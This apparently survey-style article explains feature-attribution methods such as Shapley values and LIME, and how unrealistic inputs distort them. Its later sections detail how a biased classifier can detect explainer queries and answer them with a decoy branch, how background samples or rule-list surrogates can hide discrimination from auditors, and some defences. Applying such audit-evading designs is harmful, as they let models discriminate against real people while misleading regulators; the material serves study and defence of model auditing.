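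The second test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, and fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values gave some credit to the genes the Lasso had dropped. But marginal values did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So, at least for linear models, being true to the data did not require conditional replacement.

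Conditional values also depend on which unused features the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality on 25,535 people using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index (BMI) to the features being explained, it received credit although the model never used it, and the other features became less important. In the lender example, job gets 0.275 if the analyst leaves out payslips and 0.133 if the analyst includes them.

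The distinction is useful, but it does not settle every case. An auditor looking for discrimination is asking about the model, yet the marginal values in the census experiment would have misled them. A scientist looking for causes gets little help from a method that assigns payslips as much credit as the job that produces them. Marginal replacement can also mislead the loan applicant if the second lender handles the application. It assigns no credit to having a job, but a person who finds a job will also get payslips, which will raise their score. An explanation method can account for this only if it includes the information that jobs lead to payslips and not the other way round.

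### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put that knowledge into the value function. They use

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

as Janzing and colleagues do, but they intervene on the real features instead of the form's fields. If an applicant gets a job, payslips follow. If someone hands an unemployed person a set of payslips, no job follows. A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, records which features respond to which.

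The table compares the rules for the applicant (1,1,1), with an arrow from job to payslips in the last row. Each cell lists the contributions of A, B and C.

| Value function | Lender that scores the job | Lender that scores payslips |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0,0,0) | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.275, 0.175, 0 | 0, 0.175, 0.275 |
| Conditional | 0.133, 0.183, 0.133 | 0.133, 0.183, 0.133 |
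| Causal | 0.275, 0.175, 0 | 0.133, 0.183, 0.133 |

With the first lender, payslips get no credit because they aren't in the formula and don't affect anything that is. With the second lender, the job gets 0.133 because it affects the result indirectly, by producing payslips. Marginal replacement can show only direct effects, while conditional replacement includes indirect effects but also gives credit to features that have no effect.

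Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal values explained both predictions in much the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal values attributed more of each prediction to the season, which affects the weather, and so distinguished a cool day in October from a mild one in December. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation more natural but did not test it on users.

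The user has to supply a causal order, though it can be partial. For the bikes, the long-term trend came first, then the season, then all the weather measurements together. Within each group of features, the user must also say whether the correlations come from a shared cause or from the features influencing one another. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only if they influence one another. The user cannot determine the causal order or the source of the correlations from the data. If the user reversed the arrow between job and payslips, the first lender's contributions would change from 0.275, 0.175 and 0 to 0.133, 0.183 and 0.133, even though the applicants and the formula stayed the same. The method also has to estimate how the features vary together, for which Heskes and colleagues assumed a normal distribution.

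### cc-Shapley

A causal graph of the features still leaves out the outcome that the model predicts, which can cause some of them. Martin and Haufe (2026) add the outcome to the graph in *cc-Shapley*, where "cc" stands for "causal context".

Their main example is a simulated blood test for diabetes, taken by patients who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

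where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, in grams on a natural reading, and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes. Breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes. Yet ordinary conditional Shapley values suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. The reason is that breakfast can explain away a high reading. With the noise level in the example (a standard deviation of 10), a reading of 129 means a 96% chance of diabetes if C was 30, 15% if C was 60, and about 0.1% if C was 90. Statisticians call this collider bias: two unrelated causes become correlated among cases that share the same value of their common effect.

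For each feature Xⱼ and each set S of other features, cc-Shapley uses the difference

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and averages these differences with the usual Shapley weights. It observes the feature of interest but sets the others by intervention. If someone simply set the glucose reading to 129, the reading would no longer carry any information about diabetes, so breakfast would have nothing to explain away. Its cc-Shapley value is therefore zero. The reading keeps a positive value, which takes account of what the patient ate.

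In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe removed breakfast and added BMI and long-term blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, while cc-Shapley correctly showed it as a risk factor. They also used real measurements of eight proteins, with a causal graph from earlier research, to predict the level of one of them. Several high values of the protein P38 had negative conditional Shapley values, although P38 by itself was positively associated with the target. cc-Shapley reduced such conflicts. The simulations are stronger evidence, because nobody knows the correct attributions for the proteins.

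The outcome Y in these formulas is the patient's actual condition, not a classifier's output, so cc-Shapley as published explains the disease and needs no queries to a black box. In the breakfast example, a good classifier has to subtract the effect of breakfast from the reading, so it uses C, and a larger breakfast lowers its score. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues give carbohydrates a negative contribution here. Martin and Haufe count this as an error, but it correctly describes how the classifier works, and a contribution of zero would hide the classifier's use of C.

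Martin and Haufe say their approach could also use the model's output, but they prefer the actual outcome. The contributions no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, because the method treats the feature of interest differently from the rest. The method also requires a causal graph of all the features and the outcome, with no hidden common causes, which is more than Heskes and colleagues require. It needs two fitted models for each feature in each context, and with 20 features, each feature has 524,288 possible contexts.

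## How unrealistic inputs distort explanations

LIME and marginal SHAP both query a model on combinations of values that real data never contain. Training fits the model's outputs to the training examples, so nothing corrects its outputs where there are no examples. Its scores there are extrapolations that depend on the type of model and on chance details of training. An attribution combines these scores with the scores of realistic inputs, and the resulting number doesn't show how much came from each.

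For the lender's applicant (1,1,1), the marginal SHAP calculation combines eight coalitions with four background rows, which makes 32 inputs. Eight of them are off-manifold because they have a job without payslips or payslips without a job. The share can be much higher when many features are correlated. If an explainer keeps half the pixels of a handwritten 3 and takes the rest from a handwritten 7, the result almost never looks like something a person would draw.

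### Extrapolation in trained models

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) examined how a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, behaves in such regions. They generated 200 points with two features that usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9) and an outcome that depended only on the first. Among the training points, the forest's predictions depended little on the second feature. But an input with a high first value and a low second value has almost no training points near it, so each tree predicts the average outcome of points elsewhere. Some trees average points where both features are high, and others average points where both are low. The forest's prediction for such an input therefore depends on the second feature, even though the outcome does not.

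The same problem affects permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among all the rows and records how much the model's error grows. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be recorded as pregnant. Hooker and Mentch tested the measure on simulated data with ten features, where the outcome was a weighted sum with known weights. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression ranked all ten correctly because the true relationship was linear, even where there was no data.

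Correlated features can distort the importances computed for a flexible model, but they do not always do so. When Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, the correlated pair's importance was again exaggerated for the random forest. For a neural network that fitted the data almost perfectly, the two features had about the same importance as when they were independent.

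Borgonovo and colleagues found a much larger error in SHAP's explanation of a model of Boston house prices. The model, a linear regression with an extra term for every pair of features, was the most accurate of their three on held-out houses. It predicted a price of $6,000 for a house worth $8,800, but SHAP gave the property-tax rate a contribution of $448,000. The average price was about $22,500, so the other features' contributions had to add up to about −$465,000. The model predicted a price of −$1 million for one of the spliced inputs used to calculate these contributions. Unrealistic inputs had little effect on SHAP explanations of a random forest and a neural network trained on the same data. A forest cannot predict a price like −$1 million because it only averages prices from the training data.

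Plotting the scores of all the spliced inputs, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, reveals errors this large without requiring a new model. But scores that look normal can also distort an explanation.

### Same scores, different explanations

Even extreme contributions are consistent with the lender's data. Every real applicant has A = C, so adding any multiple of A − C to the formula leaves all their scores unchanged. The table shows the contributions of A, B and C for the applicant (1,1,1) under three formulas that agree on every real applicant.

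| Formula | Score of (1,1,0) | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| original, scores the job | 0.9 | 0.275, 0.175, 0 | 0.133, 0.183, 0.133 |
| scores payslips instead | 0.3 | 0, 0.175, 0.275 | 0.133, 0.183, 0.133 |
| original + 10(A − C) | 10.9 | 5.275, 0.175, −5 | 0.133, 0.183, 0.133 |

The first two formulas belong to the two lenders already compared. Adding 10(A − C) gives two huge contributions that nearly cancel, much as in the Boston model. All of these formulas are equally accurate on real applicants, so which one a learning algorithm picks must depend on something else, such as a penalty on large weights. A plot of the spliced scores would expose the last formula, whose scores run from −9.9 to 10.9, but not the lender that scores payslips instead of jobs, whose scores all lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

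Frye and colleagues give the general version of this argument. If d hidden factors determine n features, with negligible noise, real inputs satisfy n − d equations like A − C = 0. Adding the left side of any of these equations to any of the model's inputs changes the model's formula but not its output on real data. The resulting models all have the same conditional values but can have different marginal values.

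Their original census network and the version retrained to depend less on sex are close to being such a pair of models. The retraining penalized any change in the output when they switched a person's recorded sex and left the other fields alone. The resulting marginal contribution of zero is therefore correct for the sex field, but it gives little information about how differently the network treats real men and women, whose other fields also differ.

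### Experiments with a known answer

Frye and colleagues measured how often explanations are wrong by building a problem with a known answer. Each of 10,000 simulated points had 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of the same number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy copies of one number and the remaining 15 were noisy copies of the other. An isolation forest, which flags points that random splits quickly separate from the others, identified every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if it gave the first five features the five largest contributions.

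A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with the least noise (a standard deviation of 0.01), and two-thirds were wrong at 0.15. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors throughout, although it had the advantage of drawing from the exact distribution that generated the data.

The errors arise because the splicing creates new outliers. For example, an outlier might have its first five features near 1 and its other 15 near 0. If the explainer keeps only feature 7 and fills in the rest from a background point whose features are all near 1, feature 7 becomes the only feature near 0. The forest flags the spliced point, and feature 7 gets credit for an anomaly that the explainer created. In one of the examples, feature 7 received more credit than three of the five features that were actually wrong.

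Frye and colleagues attribute this to the model's uncontrolled behaviour away from the data, but the isolation forest correctly flags a spliced point as anomalous. Even a model that handles unrealistic inputs sensibly can therefore get a misleading explanation, because the explainer compares the real input with inputs that are strange for other reasons.

Unrealistic inputs also affect global Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution to the probability of the correct class over a data set. These values add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline, so a negative value suggests that a feature makes the model worse. Frye and colleagues simulated patients who were treated more intensely when their disease was more severe. More intensely treated patients died more often overall, but slightly less often at any given severity. Marginal replacement put too much weight on rare combinations,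 such as mild disease with intense treatment, and so gave treatment a negative global value, whereas conditional replacement gave it a positive one.

They found the same pattern in a neural network that classifies abalone, a kind of sea snail, as younger or older than the median age. The network used eight features, including four weights and three lengths that are closely correlated. One feature had a large negative value under marginal replacement, while all the conditional values were positive. Nobody knows the correct attributions for the abalone, so this is weaker evidence than the outlier test, but it shows that a negative marginal value is not a good reason to delete a feature.

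### Learning which values occur together

The remedies replace unrealistic inputs, and each relies on a new model or assumption. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

Hooker and Mentch suggest removing or shuffling a feature and then retraining the model. In data on hourly bike rentals, temperature seemed important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining. However, retraining measures how well a new model can do without the feature. In the lender's data, neither the job nor payslips would matter by this measure, because each can stand in for the other. An outsider who can only query a model also usually can't retrain it.

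Conditional replacement avoids retraining the model but requires an estimate of which values occur together. Frye and colleagues tried two ways to learn this. The first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate realistic data, and uses it to fill in the removed features. The second trains a network to predict the model's score directly from the kept features. The table shows the mean squared difference between the model's actual output and each estimate of a coalition's value.

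| Data | Marginal replacement | Autoencoder | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Abalone | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Census | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

The error cannot reach zero, because part of an input does not fully determine the output. For the drug data, the lowest possible error was also about 0.044. The comparison favours conditional values by design, since they minimise this error. Direct prediction needed roughly a tenth as many queries for the same precision, but its network works for only one model, while the autoencoder can serve every model trained on the same data. Both methods require the user to trust a second network that may be as hard to inspect as the model being explained.

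Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid training a new network for each problem. They use TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets, which makes predictions from example rows supplied with the query. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests. In the others, it was only slightly less accurate than the best method and took a fraction of the time. Methods that assume a normal distribution did better on normally distributed data but deteriorated on other data. TabPFN doesn't reduce the number of coalitions, so they tested it only on data with few enough features to evaluate every coalition.

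Borgonovo and colleagues use a simpler model to correct permutation importance. They convert each feature to a normal scale by rank, predict it from the other features, and shuffle only the prediction errors. In the Boston regression, this reduced the importance of a zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72. A second method, which uses artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, reduced it only to 54. Both methods assume that the converted features follow a joint normal distribution. In theory their results should agree, so either that assumption or the estimates must be poor for these data.

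*RelShap* describes a compromise by Taufiq and colleagues that sets the kept features by intervention but discards spliced inputs that a separate classifier labels unrealistic. The result depends on how good that classifier is. For the lender's applicant, a perfect classifier would give exactly the conditional values, including the credit for payslips that the model doesn't use.

### Changing LIME's perturbations

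Hooker and Mentch expected LIME to avoid extrapolation because it examines the model close to the input. For images, whether it does depends on how LIME removes a patch. In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) studied a network that classifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities. They scored altered photographs by their distance from the training data, using the network's internal representation of each image, with higher scores indicating less realistic images.

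| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| Real photographs of celebrities | 413 |
| Altered by a normalizing flow | 398 |
| Altered by a diffusion model | 415 |
| Patches filled with their average colour | 423 |
| Patches blurred | 496 |
| Patches greyed out | 611 |
| Photographs of unrelated objects | 640 |
| Patches blacked out | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a face with blacked-out patches is less realistic than a picture that isn't of a face at all. Blacking out patches affected the explanation because it pushed the predictions towards "black hair".

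POMELO varies the whole photograph instead of individual patches, using one of two kinds of image generator. A normalizing flow converts the image into a set of numbers, mixes them with random ones and converts the result back into an image. A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it, which produces a slightly different image. POMELO measures how much each patch has changed and fits LIME's linear formula to those amounts. Its explanations overlapped more than ordinary LIME's with the areas people had marked as hair, especially when it used the normalizing flow. But this shows only that the explanations match human expectations, since the network could have used something other than hair.

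Ademi and colleagues also tested how the prediction changed as they replaced the patches that each explanation ranked highest. Each method tended to do best when the test used its own kind of replacement, so the test could not show which explanation was most faithful to the network. Producing 1,000 altered images took about 5 seconds with the flow, 35 with the diffusion model and 2 with ordinary LIME.

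The user also has to find a generator trained on similar photographs, or train one, and trust what it has learned. If every blond person in those photographs had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both. The highlighting can reveal an unwanted correlation in the data, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the eyes.

*EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It moves inputs off the data manifold, at right angles to it, in very small steps that preserve the overall shape of the data. Suppose two points are 1 apart and each moves by 0.01. Moving towards each other along the manifold reduces the distance between them by 0.02, while moving at right angles to a flat manifold increases it by at most 0.0002. Vu and colleagues prove a general version of this for small steps, comparing the worst cases in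 each direction.

EMaP first uses the UMAP algorithm to learn a map of the data with two or three dimensions. It then approximates the manifold by a flat surface around the input and around each of several other real data points. It adds random noise to each of these points, keeping only the part of the noise perpendicular to the surface, and passes the results to LIME.

Perturbing inputs at right angles to the data manifold can reveal information about a classifier that moving along the manifold can't. If all the data lie on a line, moving along it can show where a decision boundary crosses the line, but not the boundary's direction. The lender has the same problem, because realistic queries can't separate the effect of the job from that of the payslips.

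On four sets of product reviews where the relevant words were known, EMaP consistently improved LIME's precision and recall. On two sets of small images, it had the lowest infidelity of the black-box methods tested, so its explanations best predicted how the output would respond to changes. Each explanation took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, about twice as long as LIME's, after about four minutes of setup for 60,000 images. The user has to trust both the UMAP map and the flat approximations, which Vu and colleagues say can be very hard to compute correctly for complex data. The small steps also don't suit decision trees, whose scores change in jumps.

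### Explanations without new inputs

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) presents DFAX, a method that uses only real inputs and the classifier's predictions for them, with no altered inputs. For each feature, DFAX estimates how common the person's value is among inputs with the same predicted class, then subtracts how common it is among the other inputs.

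For the applicant (1,1,1), DFAX with simple proportions gives 1 to both the job and the payslips, because every approved applicant has both and no refused applicant has either. It gives 0 to the clean record, because half of each group has one. The explanation is the same whether the lender scores jobs or payslips, so DFAX describes who gets approved and not how the formula works.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten data sets against other methods, including DLIME, a version of LIME that uses real neighbours instead of altered copies. They replaced features with random noise, starting with those each method ranked highest, and recorded the average probability of the predicted class as the deletion score. A lower deletion score is better, because the probability falls quickly when the ranking is good. For the insertion score, they restored the features in the same order, so a higher score is better.

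| Method | Average deletion score | Average insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Random order | 0.571 | 0.584 |

DFAX's lead is large, and it was also the fastest method in a separate comparison on three of the data sets. But the test fills inputs with random noise, which makes them off-manifold. Li and Ting defend this by arguing that only the construction of an explanation must be limited to real data, not its evaluation. The test still measures success by the model's off-manifold behaviour, which they call irrelevant when building explanations. Li and Ting also chose each method's settings to do well on these two scores.

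DFAX assumes that each feature is informative on its own. If a lender approved only people who had either a job or a clean record but not both, each feature value would be equally common among approved and refused applicants. DFAX would give both features a score of zero, although together they determine the outcome.

### When unrealistic inputs matter

Defenders of marginal replacement can answer that a model's response to unrealistic inputs is still part of how it behaves. Chen and colleagues consider marginal values suitable for explaining a particular model for this reason. Li and Ting accept that LIME and SHAP can help someone understand a model across all possible inputs, but think this has limited practical use.

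That conclusion is premature when the inputs can change after training. Suppose the lender opens its form to freelancers, who have work but no payslips. The input (1,1,0) now describes a real person, whom the original formula approves and the payslip formula refuses. Someone without a job might also submit forged payslips, producing the input (0,1,1), which scores 0.3 under the original formula but 0.9 under the payslip formula. The lender cannot detect either problem from conditional values based on past applicants, because those values are identical for the two formulas.

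Marginal values do differ between the formulas, but they average over both inputs that may soon arrive and inputs that never will, such as the pregnant men. A lender worried about freelancers or forged payslips would learn more by scoring those applications directly with the model than by averaging them into an attribution. Users may not notice when an explanation relies on unrealistic inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one version of Shapley values the clearest, even though it draws every removed feature separately and so creates more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal replacement.

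## Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

LIME and marginal SHAP rely largely on unrealistic inputs. If a program can recognise such inputs, the owner of a biased classifier can make it respond fairly to them and still discriminate against real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built such classifiers in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. These classifiers decided real cases by race or gender alone, but most of the explanations attributed the decisions to harmless features.

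### The two-branch rule

Slack and colleagues imagine an organisation that wants to use a biased classifier f for decisions about bail, parole or credit. Customers and regulators can query the classifier, and they will probably reject it if an explanation shows that it relies on race. The organisation therefore puts f inside a larger program e, the scaffolded classifier:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) if it does not.

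The second classifier, ψ, ignores race and uses a decoy feature that nobody would object to. The model applies f to real people and ψ to most of the explainer's queries.

The organisation needs only a sample of real data to separate the two kinds of input. It makes perturbed copies of each record as LIME or SHAP would, labels them as perturbed, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell them from the originals. Slack and colleagues used a random forest with 100 trees. LIME's copies are easy to detect. When Slack and colleagues reduced real records and LIME's copies to two dimensions, the two groups were clearly separate.

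The detector doesn't need information about who is querying the model or when an audit takes place. LIME and SHAP get information about a model only from its outputs, so if most of those outputs come from ψ, a correctly calculated explanation will mostly describe ψ.

### A scaffolded lender

The lender's form can show how much a scaffold hides, with having a job as the forbidden feature. The lender approves everyone with a job (output 1) and refuses everyone else (output 0), but wants to appear to decide by the payment record. Since the payslip and job fields always match for real applicants, the scaffold can treat an input as real when they match. It then decides by the job for inputs it treats as real and by the payment record for all others.

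This works badly with only two matching fields, because half of LIME's copies still look real. Suppose the form has eight more yes/no fields that always match the job, such as whether the applicant gave an employer's address. Now all ten fields agree in only one in 512 random copies. The table shows the explanations for an applicant with a yes in every field. Here LIME uses a very wide kernel and sets removed features to 0, and SHAP uses all real applicants as the background.

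| Method | Matching fields | Job | Each other matching field | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME | 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| SHAP | 2 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| SHAP | 10 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.205 |

The payment record has no effect on the classifier's decision for any real applicant, yet with ten matching fields LIME gives the record almost all the credit. SHAP also ranks it first, but gives the ten fields a combined 0.295, more than it gives the record.

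SHAP does better partly because its contributions must add up to the applicant's output minus the average output, here 1 − 0.5. The biased branch produces both numbers because they come from real applicants. It also helps that half of the background applicants have jobs. Combining their values with this applicant's gives another realistic applicant, whom the scaffold also sends to the biased branch.

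### Results on three data sets

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three data sets. COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica collected, covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, labelled as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. For the first two, the researchers added one or two artificial decoys uncorrelated with race. For German Credit, they used an existing feature as the decoy, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

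| Data set | Feature that decides real cases | LIME ranks the decoy first | SHAP no longer ranks the sensitive feature first | The same, with two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | gender | 91% | 85% | not tested |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its weight for the decoy went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP's columns show a weaker effect than LIME's, because a feature that no longer ranks first can still rank second. In Slack and colleagues' example, the contribution SHAP assigned to race fell considerably but not to zero.

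With two decoys, ψ outputs 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. LIME then ranked the decoys first and second in nearly every case, but SHAP was harder to fool. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, which requires the contributions to add up to a set total. When no single feature accounts for that total, SHAP tends to spread it over several. In the ten-field lender example, replacing the payment record with two such decoys would give each a contribution of 0.102, compared with 0.205 for a single decoy. The forbidden feature could then rank first with a smaller contribution.

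### What the disguise costs

The detector sometimes misclassifies a real person as a perturbation, and the model then gives that person the harmless decision. The models built against LIME agreed with the original biased classifier on every held-out case. Those built against SHAP agreed on 91% of cases for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. SHAP's inputs are harder to recognise than LIME's because they combine values from the applicant and the background instead of adding random noise.

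These errors also make the SHAP results look slightly worse than they are. When the harmless branch decides a real case, an explanation that names the decoy is correct. In Communities and Crime, this must have happened in at least a quarter of cases, and probably more, because the two branches sometimes agree by chance. But Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the same attacks and got 97% to 99% agreement on that data set, so a large loss of agreement is not inevitable.

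The attack's success also depends on the detector's accuracy. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that catches every perturbed input and raises no false alarms. On COMPAS, LIME was very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. SHAP became vulnerable at about 0.45, but its explanations changed gradually as the score rose, and only a very accurate detector hid race from them completely.

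An auditor gains little by changing the explainer's settings. Varying LIME's kernel width made no difference, and neither did summarising SHAP's background data in 5 or 15 groups instead of 10. Switching from LIME to SHAP helped, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

An attacker can prepare for both methods, though. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) trained a detector on both kinds of perturbation and used it on four cybersecurity data sets, with ordinary trained models instead of single-feature rules. For a neural network that identifies fraudulent shopping sites, LIME had always ranked the protected feature third, but the scaffold removed it from the top five. SHAP had ranked it first in about 60% of cases and ranked it lower with the scaffold. The scaffolded models were about as accurate as the originals, but accuracy does not show that they were still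 as biased on real inputs, and Mia and Pritom note that their program often chose the unbiased branch.

They also tested two deceptive designs that need no detector. One, called Makrut, retrains a neural network to keep its decisions but change its probabilities, so that LIME produces an explanation the attacker has chosen. On network-intrusion data, it moved the protected feature from first place to third, but the network's F1 score fell from 82% to 77%. The other design scores cases without using the protected feature, then swaps the scores of neighbouring cases according to that feature. On phishing data, SHAP gave the feature almost no importance. Two versions that swapped scores more aggressively did not deceive SHAP.

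A scaffold still makes biased decisions about real people, so the difference in their outcomes remains visible. The COMPAS classifier puts every African-American defendant in one class and everyone else in the other, which a count of its decisions by race would show. Explanations matter more when both sides agree that outcomes differ but disagree about why.

### Misleading background data

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute of this kind in which the company leaves its model unchanged. An auditor has the model's scores for everyone in the company's data and finds that, for example, women score lower than men. The company replies that the model does not rely on sex and that acceptable differences between the groups explain the gap. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to explain the women's scores, with the men as background data.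 The contributions add up to the gap, so the auditor can see how much of it SHAP assigns to sex.

To protect privacy and save computing time, the company supplies only a sample of each group. It draws the women at random but chooses the men to make the contribution of sex as small as possible.

Suppose a lender's model gives women who rent their homes a score of 0.2 and everyone else 0.6. When SHAP compares a woman who rents with a man who rents, it attributes the whole 0.4 difference to sex. When it compares her with a man who owns his home, it attributes 0.2 to sex and 0.2 to renting. If the background data consists of men, half of whom rent, the contribution of sex averages −0.3. If the lender supplies only men who own their homes, that average is −0.2. Every man scores 0.6, so the scores don't reveal this selection.

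The trick relies on the interaction between sex and renting. If the score were a sum of separate effects, sex would get the same contribution whichever men were chosen for the comparison.

Laberge and colleagues' method first computes the sensitive feature's contribution against each possible background person. It then sets each person's probability of selection so that the average contribution is small and the distribution of scores stays close to the original. The auditor's statistical tests compare the scores of the people in the sample with those of the whole group. The company tries several settings and discards any that these tests would detect in 10% or more of trial samples.

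In 46 attacks with samples of 200 people, the sensitive feature's contribution fell by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and by about 50% on census income data and on Communities and Crime. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection.

Those tests used only scores because the auditor had no other information about the whole group. An auditor who could draw the sample directly would avoid the problem, and one who knew the men's housing status could notice that the renters were missing. The method also hides only one sensitive feature and works only with marginal replacement.

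Mia and Pritom found this attack weaker than the others. With Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP, its effects were erratic, and the protected feature kept about the same importance. In a linear model, the feature's contribution changed sign but stayed about as large, so the attack did not hide it. Choosing different people from a single group could not have changed the sign there, so their background data probably mixed the groups.

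### A surrogate that looks fairer than the model

A company can also write the explanation itself. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a black box but treat two groups more equally. It minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

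where unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A larger β favours lists that look fairer. The program produces many lists, and the company shows the auditor the most convenient one.

For the census income data, the black box was a random forest. The chosen rule list agreed with it on 90.8% of people and had an unfairness of 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the forest. For predictions of reoffending, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement was only 74.8%. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature of the income model but the least important feature of the rule list.

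High agreement with the model is weak evidence that a surrogate reproduces the model's gap, because a surrogate can hide the gap by changing few predictions. To remove a gap of 0.13, it needs to change its predictions for only 13% of the women. It can match the model for everyone else, so it still agrees on more than 87% of people.

The company has even more freedom when it explains a decision about one person, because the rules have to match the model only for that person. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women with unfavourable income predictions whose most similar records showed a gap between men and women. With the strongest fairness setting, they found a list of rules for each woman that gave her the same prediction as the model and showed no gap among those records.

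A surrogate that makes a model look fairer than it is can still agree closely with that model on new people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this on four data sets in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. They built surrogates with at most half the unfairness of the models they imitated. Agreement was above 81% on COMPAS and above 90% on the other three data sets. It was about as high for people whose records were not used to build the surrogates, and with other models trained on the same data.

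They suggest finding the least and most unfair surrogates that still imitate the model well. If the two differ widely in fairness, a fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair. An auditor who can query the model with real applicants' data can also measure the gap without a surrogate.

### Explanations from an interested party

A company may not need any special technique to give a misleading explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that prefers one demographic group. The bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant that double the income would have been enough, and leave out that belonging to another group would have been enough too.

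*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial cases from cooperative ones. A developer looking for faults in a model wants the most informative explanation, while a lender that expects a refused applicant to contest the decision wants one that is hard to challenge. The lender usually chooses the explanation method, its settings and the background data, and it also controls the exact shape of the model's decision boundary.

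These choices leave a company plenty of room to pick the explanation it prefers. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction of the same model and got clearly different explanations. In the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Nobody can say which of several reasonable explanations is the true one, so it is hard to prove that a company chose dishonestly.

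They conclude that such explanations are unsuitable as a way to hold companies to account and that examiners should test decisions directly. Where society is unwilling to give a company any discretion, they recommend banning black boxes and requiring models that people can read.

Their argument is strongest when the company supplies the explanation. A regulator could remove most of the company's choices by fixing the method, settings and background data in advance and running the calculation itself. But the company would still control the model's behaviour, which is enough to build a scaffold.

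### Looking for the second branch

Carmichael and Scheirer designed a defence for an auditor who can only query a model and see its final decisions. The auditor needs a separate set of realistic records. Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the attacker does not know which explainer the auditor uses or when the audit takes place.

Their method looks for decisions that don't fit their surroundings. It finds an input's nearest neighbours among the auditor's real records and computes

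score = d_other / (d_same + d_other),

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision and d_other is the distance to those with a different one. If the neighbours with the same decision are at a distance of 3 and the others at a distance of 1, the score is 0.25, which is suspiciously low.

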